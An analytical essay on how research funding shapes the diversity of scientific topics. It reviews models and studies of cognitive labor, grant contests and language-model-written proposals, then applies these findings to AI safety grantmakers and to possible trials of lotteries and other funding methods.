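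The Good Science Project proposes an experiment in which NIH would randomly assign proposals to two tracks, one of which would favor new investigators and those with only one grant. NIH could compare the results per dollar in each track. If NIH also counted the topics each track funded, the experiment would show whether spreading money widens the range of research.

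## Why researchers and funders converge on the same topics

Spreading money over more scientists widens a field only if those scientists choose different problems. They often have good reasons to choose the same ones, even when reviewers have no bias against new ideas.

### How sensible choices can add up badly

Philip Kitcher modeled this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In his model, a community can attack a question in two ways. Each becomes more likely to work as more people pursue it, but with diminishing returns. Suppose ten researchers choose between approaches A and B, and *n* researchers on an approach give it these chances of success:

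A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>)

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>)

A researcher who wants to work on the approach more likely to succeed will choose A. If all ten choose A, the field has a 59.9% chance of an answer. The tenth researcher adds almost nothing to A's chance of success, but would raise B's from zero to 15% by switching. The table shows the chance that at least one approach works, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

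| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 65.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 68.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 70.3% |

Kitcher suggested that ambition can help spread researchers across different approaches. If everyone on the successful approach shares the credit equally, an approach becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded. In the example, researchers settle into a seven-to-three split, where nobody gains by switching and the field does almost as well as it can.

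In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens took into account that, in real science, the first team to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. This makes the less promising approach riskier to join, because researchers who choose it may succeed and still be beaten to the discovery. Strevens argues that the rule suits science because a second discovery of the same thing adds little, so society should favor the more promising approach. In the example, an eighth researcher joins A if each side is equally likely to be first when both succeed. Eight is slightly too many, but much better than ten.

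A field can also be too scattered. Suppose an approach needs at least four people to have any chance of success, and ten researchers are split evenly among five approaches, two on each. All five will fail, and no researcher can fix this by moving alone, because the approach they join would still have only three people.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated researchers who tested two methods, shared results with some or all colleagues and then used whichever method looked better. Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often. After a few unlucky results, the whole group could drop the better method, and then nobody collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients'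 stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea until Marshall and Warren revived it three decades later.

Suppose a first test makes a good method look bad 20% of the time. If the whole field relies on one test, it has a 20% chance of dropping the method. If three isolated groups each run their own test, the chance that all three drop it is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. Stubborn researchers offer similar protection. But Zollman found that groups that were both stubborn and isolated stayed divided too long, so diversity helps most when researchers eventually agree on what the evidence supports.

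Later work has weakened these results. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, objected that the scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models know how many people work on each approach and agree on its chances of success. When simulated scientists could see only some of their colleagues' choices, or disagreed about the chances, they no longer divided themselves well among the approaches. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that Zollman's effect appears mainly when a question is hard to settle because the methods are nearly equal, the studies are small and few researchers are involved. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that deliberately seeking unexplored approaches need not be the best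 strategy either. The models explain how a field could become too uniform, but can't show how often this happens in real fields.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A funder that thinks too many scientists work on one topic can offer money for work on another. Myers (2016) points out in *The Direction of Biomedical Science* that policymakers usually change the rewards and let scientists respond, rather than assigning them to topics.

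*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined NIH's targeted calls, which set money aside for research on a stated subject. The data cover 2002 to 2009, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. Myers compared the wording of each call with scientists' earlier publications, then estimated how similarity and money affected who applied. Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

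Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a project that was one standard deviation less similar to their past work. An earlier abstract of Myers's study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. The step is not large. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and developing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. In the study's online appendix, Myers attributes scientists' reluctance to switch partly to laboratory equipment, which often costs over $100,000 apiece, and partly to specialized knowledge and personal preferences.

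The estimate may be too high, because NIH staff told Myers that they design these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may avoid those topics for other reasons, such as poor prospects. Congress also influences the choice of topics and may push toward diseases where the science is promising, which would make the estimate too low. Myers also studied decisions to apply rather than careers, and a scientist who ignores one call might respond to a decade of steady funding.

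For funders who hope to redirect a field, the results suggest looking first for people whose work is already close to the neglected topic, or who have not yet settled on a subject. Paying established scientists to change topics will usually cost more. However, Myers concludes that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the added cost. This conclusion is less secure than the finding that changing topics is expensive, because the 2018 abstract had described the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research as about equal.

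A modest funding call is unlikely to distort a field by pulling many established scientists away from other work. A large program that lasts for years is a greater risk because it could draw in many students who then build their skills and laboratories around its topic. The same switching costs that keep established scientists from moving would make it hard for these students to leave when the money ends.

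NIH's recent move away from targeted calls gives researchers more choice, but it removes a way to support work that the ordinary process neglects. When Thomas Insel directed NIH's mental health institute, he said the institute used such calls partly for "high-risk science that may suffer in peer review".

### Wasted effort and safe proposals

Competition for grants can also affect what scientists propose and how much time they spend proposing it. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model the time. Each scientist has a project of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal:

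payoff = (scientific value + private rewards) × chance of funding − net cost of writing

The private rewards of winning a grant include promotion and prestige. The net loss from applying is the research a scientist gives up to write the proposal, minus whatever the writing adds to the project. Good ideas are easier to write up well, so competition helps the funder find them, but it also forces applicants to outdo one another. If reviewers can rank proposals perfectly, the standard required to win rises until the weakest winner has lost as much by writing the proposal as the grant is worth.

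In Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative settings with perfect ranking, cutting the share of scientists funded from 45% to 15% raises the average value of a funded project from 0.66 to 0.81. But the research lost to writing proposals rises from 0.38 to 0.63 per funded project, so the net gain falls from 0.28 to 0.18. The net gain approaches zero as the number of awards shrinks to one. This effect is weaker when reviewing is noisy, because extra polish is then less likely to change the result. Private rewards for winning a grant increase the waste, because they lead all applicants to put more work into proposals without helping the funder choose, and they can make the whole program a net loss for science.

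In the model, a lottery avoids the problem. Drawing winners at random from the best 45% of proposals produces the same net gain per grant as a competition that funds 45% of proposals, no matter how few the lottery funds. The average winning proposal is less valuable, but scientists also waste less time.

The evidence for these predictions is mixed. In 2014 an Australian funder halved the length of its application, and researchers spent more time on it. That fits the model, in which effort depends on the prize and the number of awards rather than on the form. But three-quarters of applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants said a lottery had not changed how long they spent applying, whereas the model predicts they would spend less. Gross and Bergstrom also chose the model's settings for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

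This model takes the projects as given, so it can't explain why proposals might be safe. A second model, by Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, addresses that question. It assumes that scientists value an experiment by how much it changes beliefs:

value of an experiment = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the change in beliefs)

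An experiment's estimated value depends on who predicts the result and whose beliefs it might change. Suppose an experiment could settle whether there is life on Mars, and 70% of scientists in the field are sure there is none while 30% are equally sure there is. A scientist in the minority expects the result to change the minds of 70% of the field, so she values publishing it at 0.7. Reviewers who ask what they themselves would learn value the proposal at 0, because each is already sure of the answer. Reviewers who ask what their colleagues would learn value it at 0.42 on average (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

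A grant panel therefore can't reward a scientist's private hunch the way a journal can once the hunch has proved right. Applicants do better by proposing questions that the panel already considers open, which will often be the same for everyone. A simple remedy that follows from the model is to ask reviewers how a result might change other scientists' minds, but nobody seems to have tested this on real panels. The demand for early data may also make applicants more cautious. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a theoretical study in which this demand makes grant proposals more conservative than papers submitted to journals.

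Myers (2024) argues in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* that the effort put into grant proposals is not all wasted. Some of it counts as research, because writing a proposal can improve the idea. Myers analyzed survey answers from 2,640 American professors, who expected to spend an average of 7 hours a week raising money over the next five years. After adjusting for expected funding and other differences, those who expected to spend more time raising money did not expect to spend significantly less on research. Teaching and administration cut into research time more than fundraising did.

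These are forecasts by the roughly 3% of invited professors who answered, and people with exciting ideas may plan to do more of both activities. Myers also cites a survey in which applicants for federal grants said that 38% of their time on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. That figure alone is weak evidence against the contest model. Gross and Bergstrom had already assumed that scientists recover a third of the effort they put into proposals, and in their model the size of this share doesn't affect how much is wasted, because scientists who gain more from writing write more.

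Myers argues more convincingly that society gains much more from a good idea than the scientist does. If writing proposals improves ideas, much of the benefit goes to other people, and scientists ignore that benefit when they decide how hard to work. Some of the effort that looks wasteful to them could therefore be worthwhile for society. This is a reply to the complaint that proposals waste time, but not to the complaint that scientists choose safe topics, since they may be spending those hours shaping their ideas to suit a review panel.

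### What happens when a star dies

Scientists may also stay out of a subject because a leading figure dominates it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used an algorithm that groups papers by their words and subject keywords to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They compared these subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists had survived.

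After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The number of NIH grants supporting the work changed in the same way. The outsiders' share grew for years. They came mostly from other fields rather than from the star's direct competitors, and they drew on different earlier research. Their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

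The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, and outsiders also became more active after sudden deaths, which nobody could have anticipated. This is good evidence that a star's presence had kept some people out. It does not show that the field would have been better without the star, whose work may have created the subfield, and it does not measure what the newcomers stopped doing elsewhere.

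Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living star scientists used their influence over grants or journals to block newcomers. More likely, outsiders were reluctant to challenge them, since outsiders mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. After a star died, however, fewer outsiders entered when the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals. A funder could reduce that obstacle by bringing in reviewers from outside the subfield. It would be harder to persuade people to apply if they expect to lose an argument with a celebrated scientist.

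### Language models and similar proposals

A newer possible cause of convergence is the use of language models to write proposals. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones, and 131,000 public awards from both agencies. They compared the vocabulary of each abstract with that of human and machine text to estimate how much of the abstract a model had written or altered. Model use rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of a model and another in which a model seemed to have produced about 10 to 15% of the text.

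They measured each abstract's distinctiveness as the average distance between its embedding and those of the grants that the same agency had funded the year before. They then compared proposals and awards by the same investigator. The table shows the difference between heavy use (the 75th percentile) and light use (the 25th).

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards, in percentile points | About −5 | About −4 |
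| Chance of funding, in percentage points | No clear difference | About +4 |
| Papers from the grant so far | No clear difference | About +5% |
| Highly cited papers so far | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Comparing proposals by the same investigator removes lasting differences in talent or style, but people may use a model more for routine proposals than for unusual ones. Qian and colleagues therefore call their results correlations. They found no link with funding at NSF, but the sample there was less than half as large, so this is weak evidence that the agencies differ. The output figures cover only the first year or two of each grant, which is too soon to judge novel work.

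The researchers also tested whether language models merely make different ideas sound alike. Having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 hardly changed their average distinctiveness, which suggests that the ideas themselves were closer to recently funded work. But this test may not reflect what happens when a model drafts an abstract from a few notes and has more room to supply familiar ideas. The study also compared proposals only within the same year, so it does not show that either agency's whole portfolio has narrowed.

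Detecting the use of language models is getting harder too. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words that these models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, the frequency of these words rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder. By 2026 it had fallen well below its peak at NSF and in Britain but was still rising at NIH. Scientists might be using models less, or newer models might write less recognizably, and word counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

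### Would more funders mean more topics?

If one agency's past choices shape what scientists propose to it, several independent funders might sustain more approaches. Direct evidence for this is very thin, and no published study seems to have compared the topics of similar fields that differ mainly in how many funders they have. Economists have neglected grants in general, and *Scientific Grant Funding* notes that grants have received less scholarly attention than prizes or patents.

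The theoretical case for having several funders depends on how independent they are. If five funders each have a 20% chance of liking an unusual idea and judge it separately, the idea has a 67% chance of finding a backer. If they all follow the same opinion half the time, the chance falls to 44%, and if they always do, it is 20%, the same as with a single funder. Funders that use the same reviewers, read the same citation counts and admire the same scientists may be much less independent than they appear, and can end up backing the same people, as Aagaard and colleagues warned.

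Having more funders could also reduce the time scientists waste competing for grants. In Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, being able to submit a proposal to several funders works roughly like a higher funding rate, which reduces waste when awards are scarce. But if each funder asks for its own form and early data, scientists could lose the time they saved.

The star-death study indirectly supports the case for independent funding, because newcomers were less common where a star's circle could limit access to money. A more direct test would compare a field's topics before and after a foundation starts or stops funding it. A new foundation usually brings more money as well as a new judgment about what to fund, so the best comparison would be with fields where an existing funder raised its spending by a similar amount.

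## Which findings carry over to AI safety grantmaking

None of the grant studies described so far looked at AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Whether their results apply depends on whether the field meets the conditions that produced those results. Most of what outsiders know about those conditions in AI safety comes from the funders, who have an interest in making their methods look good.

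### How AI safety funders choose

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its staff choose the grants and find most projects through their own research rather than open applications. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. The organization committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser (2026) writes in a call for job applicants, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Part of the job is to spot a gap in the field, design an organization to fill it and recruit a founder.

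The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on part-time evaluators. Twelve took part in 2025. For each application, they drew a curve showing how much good they thought each additional dollar would do, and they revised their curves after talking to each other. In effect, the evaluators then took turns giving money to whichever application would do the most good with the next dollar, according to their own curves. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

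Starting in 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 small grants, worth just under $35 million in total. It relied on people who worked mainly on AI safety and spent little time choosing grants. It closed in August 2026, and its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives people it trusts, called regrantors, a budget to grant as they like. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million.

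The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works more like a research council. Its Alignment Project received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

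### How the field differs from those studied

Very few organizations control AI safety funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough estimates for eight private funders in 2025, and Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of their total. The formula for counting effective topics, applied to funders, gives 1.9 effective funders for that year. Forecasts for 2026 imply about 3.0, but they include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Both numbers probably overstate the number of independent funding sources. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in 2026.

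Many applicants for AI safety grants have no permanent job to return to. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) points out that people who can't get funding in time may choose a safer option, such as a PhD. AI companies also want to hire these people, whereas a biology professor who loses a grant rarely has a comparable job offer. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete with the companies.

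Citations also leave out much of what funders want. Muehlhauser's wish list includes a credible scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors, either of which could succeed without producing a cited paper.

The most important difference is that some projects could do harm, for example by helping developers build more powerful systems before anyone can control them. The usual argument for taking risks assumes that a failed project is worth about zero. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a result worth 100 beat a safer project worth 8. If the risky project also has a 5% chance of doing 60 units of harm, its expected value falls from 10 to 7. A large portfolio doesn't remove this problem, because a funder with 100 such projects can expect five to do harm as well as ten to succeed.

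### Do AI safety reviewers penalize unusual projects?

Novel proposals were penalized where experts scored applications and the funder could support only a few. The Alignment Project most closely resembles those settings. It funded about 7% of applications and assessed feasibility at the first stage, which the European Research Council no longer does. The evidence that review panels are cautious therefore applies fairly well to government programs like this one, although its reviewers were also told to look for innovation.

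It carries over less well to SFF, whose method lets a project get funded with support from only some of the evaluators. In 2025 the evaluators worked in three groups. One gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, $1,561,000, another gave it $46,000, and the third gave it nothing. SFF also calculated grants from the average of all the evaluators' curves, which would have given the institute nothing. Of the 88 grants that year, 33 got money from only one of the three groups.

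Those zeros exaggerate the disagreement. Evaluators have little reason to add money to a project others have already funded, and the averaged curves controlled only $3.6 million. The pattern also doesn't show that the disputed projects were good. Among the rejected machine-learning papers Wang studied, those with one strong supporter did no better than papers chosen at random.

Caution can also come from the organization that hosts a fund. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), by the departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund, says that many of the most exciting grants were legally complicated or could have damaged the host charity's reputation. Examples include grants to individuals, grants to companies, and grants for work close to policy. Over time, these concerns narrowed the range of grants the fund's head was willing to consider, and bolder reviewers would not have solved that problem.

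### Discretion without a record of outside reviews

ARPA-E's program directors backed disputed proposals with no clear loss of short-term results. They worked toward measurable targets, and Goldstein and Kearney could check the directors' choices against outside reviewers' scores.

Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have similar freedom to back disputed ideas and often know their field well. But it is harder to check how they use that freedom, because AI safety has no target as easy to measure as the price of a battery, and the funder does not mention outside scores in its public account of its process. The study of NIH fellowships, in which staff seemed to choose future scientists less well than reviewers did, is a closer match for grants that help newcomers enter AI safety. Staff may know little about these applicants that an outside reviewer would not.

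Regranting goes further, since one person can approve a grant. Manifund argues in *Regranting in 2026* that because a few big successes justify this kind of giving, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." Its example is Timaeus, a research group that four regrantors helped start in 2023 with $143,000. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. The early money may well have been important, but a list of successes can't show how many similar grants achieved nothing, or whether Timaeus would have found another backer. A later grant from another AI safety funder is also weak evidence that the research was good, because the two funders may share assumptions.

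### Does a young field need concentrated expert judgment?

Defenders of staff discretion often argue that few people are qualified to judge AI safety projects. The field has few established methods, and many applicants have short records. Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, has followed their results, and has private information about how grantees perform. A panel of respected outsiders might also be bad at designing a new organization and finding someone to lead it, which takes more time and background knowledge than judging an application.

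Adding reviewers may not make a funder's scores more accurate if the new reviewers are less informed or make the same errors. Suppose an expert's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with projects' true value, and a less informed reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.2. If everyone's errors are independent and their scores equally spread out, averaging the expert with two of the less informed reviewers gives a correlation of 0.48, slightly lower than the expert's alone. Averaging three such experts gives 0.71, but if they make exactly the same errors, the correlation stays at 0.5.

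The example supports using experts, but not putting them all in one organization. Experts' shared assumptions have been tested least in a young field. In Zollman's simulations, researchers who all saw the same early results could abandon the better method too soon. A field with one dominant funder faces a similar danger, because the funder's mistakes about what matters can influence which organizations exist. EA Funds makes a related argument for open applications. It expects many of its best grants to go to projects its staff "wouldn't have known to solicit".

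A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had served as an SFF evaluator, objected that SFF hires evaluators for a month or two and has them direct millions of dollars using fairly simple judgments. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that most of SFF's work is responding to applications, whereas the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and creating organizations. He added that Coefficient Giving had unfavorable information about some of SFF's grantees that evaluators with less time might have missed.

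The reply explains why a funder might need some full-time specialists, but it does not show that they choose better among ordinary applications, and nobody seems to have compared the results. The departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund doubts that the field's greatest need is more hours of evaluation, and thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about a subject. A sensible division of labor would have specialists create organizations and several independent groups judge applications.

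### Where a lottery would fit

Drawing lots makes sense when a funder has more good proposals than money, reviewers can't rank them reliably, and a poor choice does no harm beyond wasting the grant. Coefficient Giving's most ambitious grants don't meet the first condition, because its staff often create the project themselves and there is no pool of proposals to draw from.

Small grants are a better fit. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new project housed at Manifund, distributed $1 million among 33 projects, with an average grant of about $30,000. Reviewers screened out 143 of the 581 applications and endorsed 91, so nearly two-thirds of the endorsed projects were not funded. If reviewers were confident about the best 15, they could have funded those and chosen the other 18 by lottery from the remaining 76.

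Funders that use a lottery also need to check projects for potential harm before the draw. A dangerous project that passes the quality threshold has the same chance as every other project in the pool, whereas a reviewer with a vague worry might have turned it down. Funders already disagree about which projects are dangerous. According to Manifund, SFF's organizers asked nine outside organizations in 2026 for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, mostly because people disputed whether the grants would do more good than harm. A funder using a lottery could take disputed projects out of the pool and assess them separately.

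### Long support for people with short records

The success of Howard Hughes investigators, who had outstanding records and university posts, is poor evidence for funding newcomers to AI safety. An AI safety funder that required similar records would have very few people to choose from. Canada's Foundation Grants suggest that relying on past work tends to favor researchers who already have funding.

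Part of the Hughes model is already common in AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made its 2025 grants for the general support of an organization, program or researcher, so recipients should have had considerable freedom to change direction. But they lacked a long commitment. SFF requires a new application for each round, changes its evaluators between rounds, and warns in its guidance that past funding does not guarantee more. Coefficient Giving has made larger commitments to established groups, including more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Those commitments are still much shorter than a seven-year Hughes appointment.

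In Myers and Tham's survey experiment, longer grants made tenured professors, and only them, slightly more willing to take risks. This result is a limited guide for AI safety grantmaking, because independent AI safety researchers don't have tenure but also don't face a tenure review before a grant ends. A three-year guarantee could matter much more to someone choosing between a research group and an AI company than to a professor adding one grant to several others, though nobody has tested this.

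Manso's theory supports tolerating failure when people would work hard anyway. Researchers who turn down a company salary to work on safety have given some evidence that they would. However, a very long funding guarantee has an unusual drawback in this field. Coefficient Giving has a team planning for the possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, arrives within a few years. If it does, a research question worth funding now may become irrelevant before a seven-year grant ends. A funder could reduce this problem by guaranteeing a researcher's salary while letting them choose new questions.

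### Why speed may matter more here

In the earlier comparison of a careful nine-month review with an immediate one, the immediate review was better if projects lost more than about 3% of their value per month. If a typical AI safety project loses half its value in 18 months, it loses 3.8% a month, and the immediate review is better. If it takes three years to lose half its value, it loses 1.9% a month, and the careful review is better. Work on the safety of a particular generation of models may lose value at the faster rate, and basic theory at the slower one.

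Fast funding also helps people without other income. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, offers grants of up to $20,000 through an application that takes about 15 minutes, and decides in five days on average. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. That is many more than Fast Grants made during the pandemic, but BlueDot's figures don't measure what the grants achieved.

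SFF combines a fast stage with a slow one. About 40 people, called speculators, can each approve early grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The full process then takes six to eight months. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications that reached evaluators had already received an early grant. A speculator's approval therefore works a little like a golden ticket, since one person can get a project into the main competition, but it does not guarantee the project more money.

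The case for fast grants carries over well to small projects with little potential for harm, but is weaker for large projects. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the founder to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That may have been a good decision, but the largest awards from Fast Grants were $500,000, so that program's record is little evidence about decisions of this size. Taking time to ask critics what could go wrong is also more valuable when a project could cause harm.

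### When evaluators' time is scarcer than money

Studies of Canadian and American scientists mostly found that doubling a grant less than doubled the output. This supports smaller grants only if a funder has other recipients of similar ability and the staff to find them. AI safety may have enough such recipients, but it often lacks the staff. Muehlhauser writes that when Coefficient Giving fails to hire a grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually stay in an account for another year.

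Suppose that a grant's output rises with its size to the power of 0.7, and that investigating a grant takes 50 hours whatever its size. A $20 million grant is 200 times the size of a $100,000 grant but produces only about 41 times as much. A funder short of money should prefer 200 small grants, but one short of staff should prefer the large grant, because in the same 50 hours it could make only one small grant. The tendency toward very large grants may therefore be a reasonable response to a shortage of evaluators, even if returns diminish steeply.

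It can still leave small projects without funding, and large organizations have to start small. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. One solution is to have another organization make the small grants. Coefficient Giving did this in September 2026, when it moved its program for people changing careers to BlueDot and provided funding for it.

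The Canadian estimates hardly carry over, because they measure papers and citations and don't cover the cost of computing power or of matching salaries at AI companies. Those costs could make a group ineffective below a certain size. Once a group has enough computing power and staff, its returns may diminish as quickly as other groups' do, but funders would have to measure this with outcomes other than citations.

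### How independent are the funders?

The argument for having several funders applies more strongly here than in most of science, because so much of the money comes from one organization. It depends on the funders judging projects separately, and in AI safety they overlap in several ways:

- **Donors.** Moskovitz and Tallinn both gave to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expects to distribute about $45 million in that round.
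- **Evaluators.** Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares evaluated grants for SFF in 2025 and joined the Lightcone Commons evaluators in 2026. The first reviewers for grantmaking.ai were three Manifund regrantors, according to *Find funding fast*.
- **Endorsements.** When one regrantor backed Timaeus's first proposal, two others added money partly because of that endorsement, as *Why self-fund your regranting?* describes.
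- **Companies.** OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, although its research may bear on how the company should behave.

Three regrantors who copy one judgment give an unusual idea only one chance of support, though copying can be sensible if the first regrantor knows more. The number of funders can also shrink quickly. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 the fund had relied on two other funds to choose its grants, and both are closing.

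Lightcone Commons could reduce or increase the overlap. Its funders choose which evaluators to follow, can bring in their own, and split the cost when they like the same project. Applicants fill in one form for many funders, which should reduce the effort wasted on proposals. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that without the platform, new donors would give to conservative regranting organizations that "make correlated mistakes". The platform reduces that danger only if its funders don't all follow the same few evaluators.

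More independence among funders also makes dangerous projects more likely to be funded, because they too get more chances. If each of five funders independently has a 5% chance of overlooking a serious danger, the project has a 23% chance of finding a backer. Funders could limit this risk by sharing evidence of possible harm while withholding their opinions of a project's merit until each has decided. They should also share facts about funding because, as Muehlhauser mentions, an evaluator may think an organization needs money when it has just won a large grant that few people know about.

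### What funders could test

A randomized trial of funding methods needs more grants than most AI safety funders make. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) calculated how large a trial would have to be to compare a lottery with the usual committee in a British program that funds evaluations of health treatments. The trial would need 132 funded grants in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations. With a 20% success rate, those 264 grants would require 1,320 applications. At 180 suitable applications a year, allocating the grants would take 7.3 years, and the final results on patients would arrive around year 17.

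The calculation behind such numbers is

grants per group = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference to detect in standard deviations, *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual significance threshold, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection or 1.28 for a 90% chance. With 50 grants per group and an 80% chance, a funder could detect only differences of about 0.57 standard deviations after a small correction for sample size. That is enough to move a middling grant to the 72nd percentile, and few changes in funding rules are likely to have so large an effect.

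A trial that measures rare successes needs many more grants. Telling a 5% breakthrough rate from a 10% one would take 430 grants per group, or 860 in total. SFF recommended 115 grants in its main round of 2026, so it would need more than seven rounds of that size to run such a trial. Coefficient Giving made about 232 relevant grants in 2025 and would need almost four years, even if every grant could be included. BlueDot makes enough grants, but breakthroughs are a poor measure for awards averaging $7,200. It could instead measure how many recipients still work on AI safety a year later. With 638 people per group, it could detect a rise from 50% to 58%. For instance, it might randomly offer half of its successful applicants a grant that lasts twice as long, with the same monthly amount.

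Funders can learn a good deal without a full trial. The easiest step is to have evaluators record a score and a short forecast before they discuss a proposal. Two years later, the funder could see whose forecasts were accurate and whether discussion had improved them. SFF's evaluators already produce numbers for every application they consider, so the fund could compare projects that had one strong supporter with those that had broad support. With 33 grants supported by one group and 55 supported by more, SFF could detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger in a single round. Combining several rounds would let it detect smaller ones.

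Funders should also follow the applicants they reject. The 41 shortlisted projects that the Alignment Project turned down are a natural comparison group for the 60 it funded. The comparison would be more convincing if it were limited to projects that scored just above or just below the funding line. Because some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere, the comparison can show how much a grant adds to what other funders would have done, but not what the work would have been without any grant. A platform shared by many funders could track rejected applicants more easily than one funder could.

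Choosing among borderline projects by lottery would remove most of the doubt about whether the funded and unfunded groups were alike to begin with. A funder could approve its clear favorites as usual, exclude any project with a serious risk of harm, and draw the last ten winners at random from the next 20 projects. Five rounds would provide 50 funded and 50 unfunded projects, enough to detect a large effect of funding. If evaluators also made a sealed ranking before each draw, as suggested earlier for Austria's lottery, the funder could learn whether they can rank these projects accurately.

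Stafford and colleagues suggest that funders can study a lottery without holding one. In what they call a shadow experiment, a funder makes its decisions as usual and then calculates what a draw from the same proposals would have produced. Suppose that 30 of grantmaking.ai's 91 endorsed projects had come from first-time applicants. A draw for 33 places would pick about 11 of those 30 on average, and seldom fewer than seven. If reviewers had picked only four, they would have been favoring established applicants, though perhaps for good reasons. The same method could show whether evaluators narrow the range of topics, but not whether the lottery's choices would have led to better research.

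All of these tests need a measure of success that funders choose in advance. For AI safety, reviewers who don't know which projects won funding could compare completed work two pieces at a time, including software, policy proposals and failed experiments that taught others something. They should score possible harm separately, so that an impressive result that also made AI more dangerous doesn't count simply as a success. Funders who expect major changes in AI within a few years also need early measures, such as whether a project produced what it promised or whether another team used its results. These will probably undervalue slow theoretical work, so a funder should not cut its funding based on a two-year comparison.
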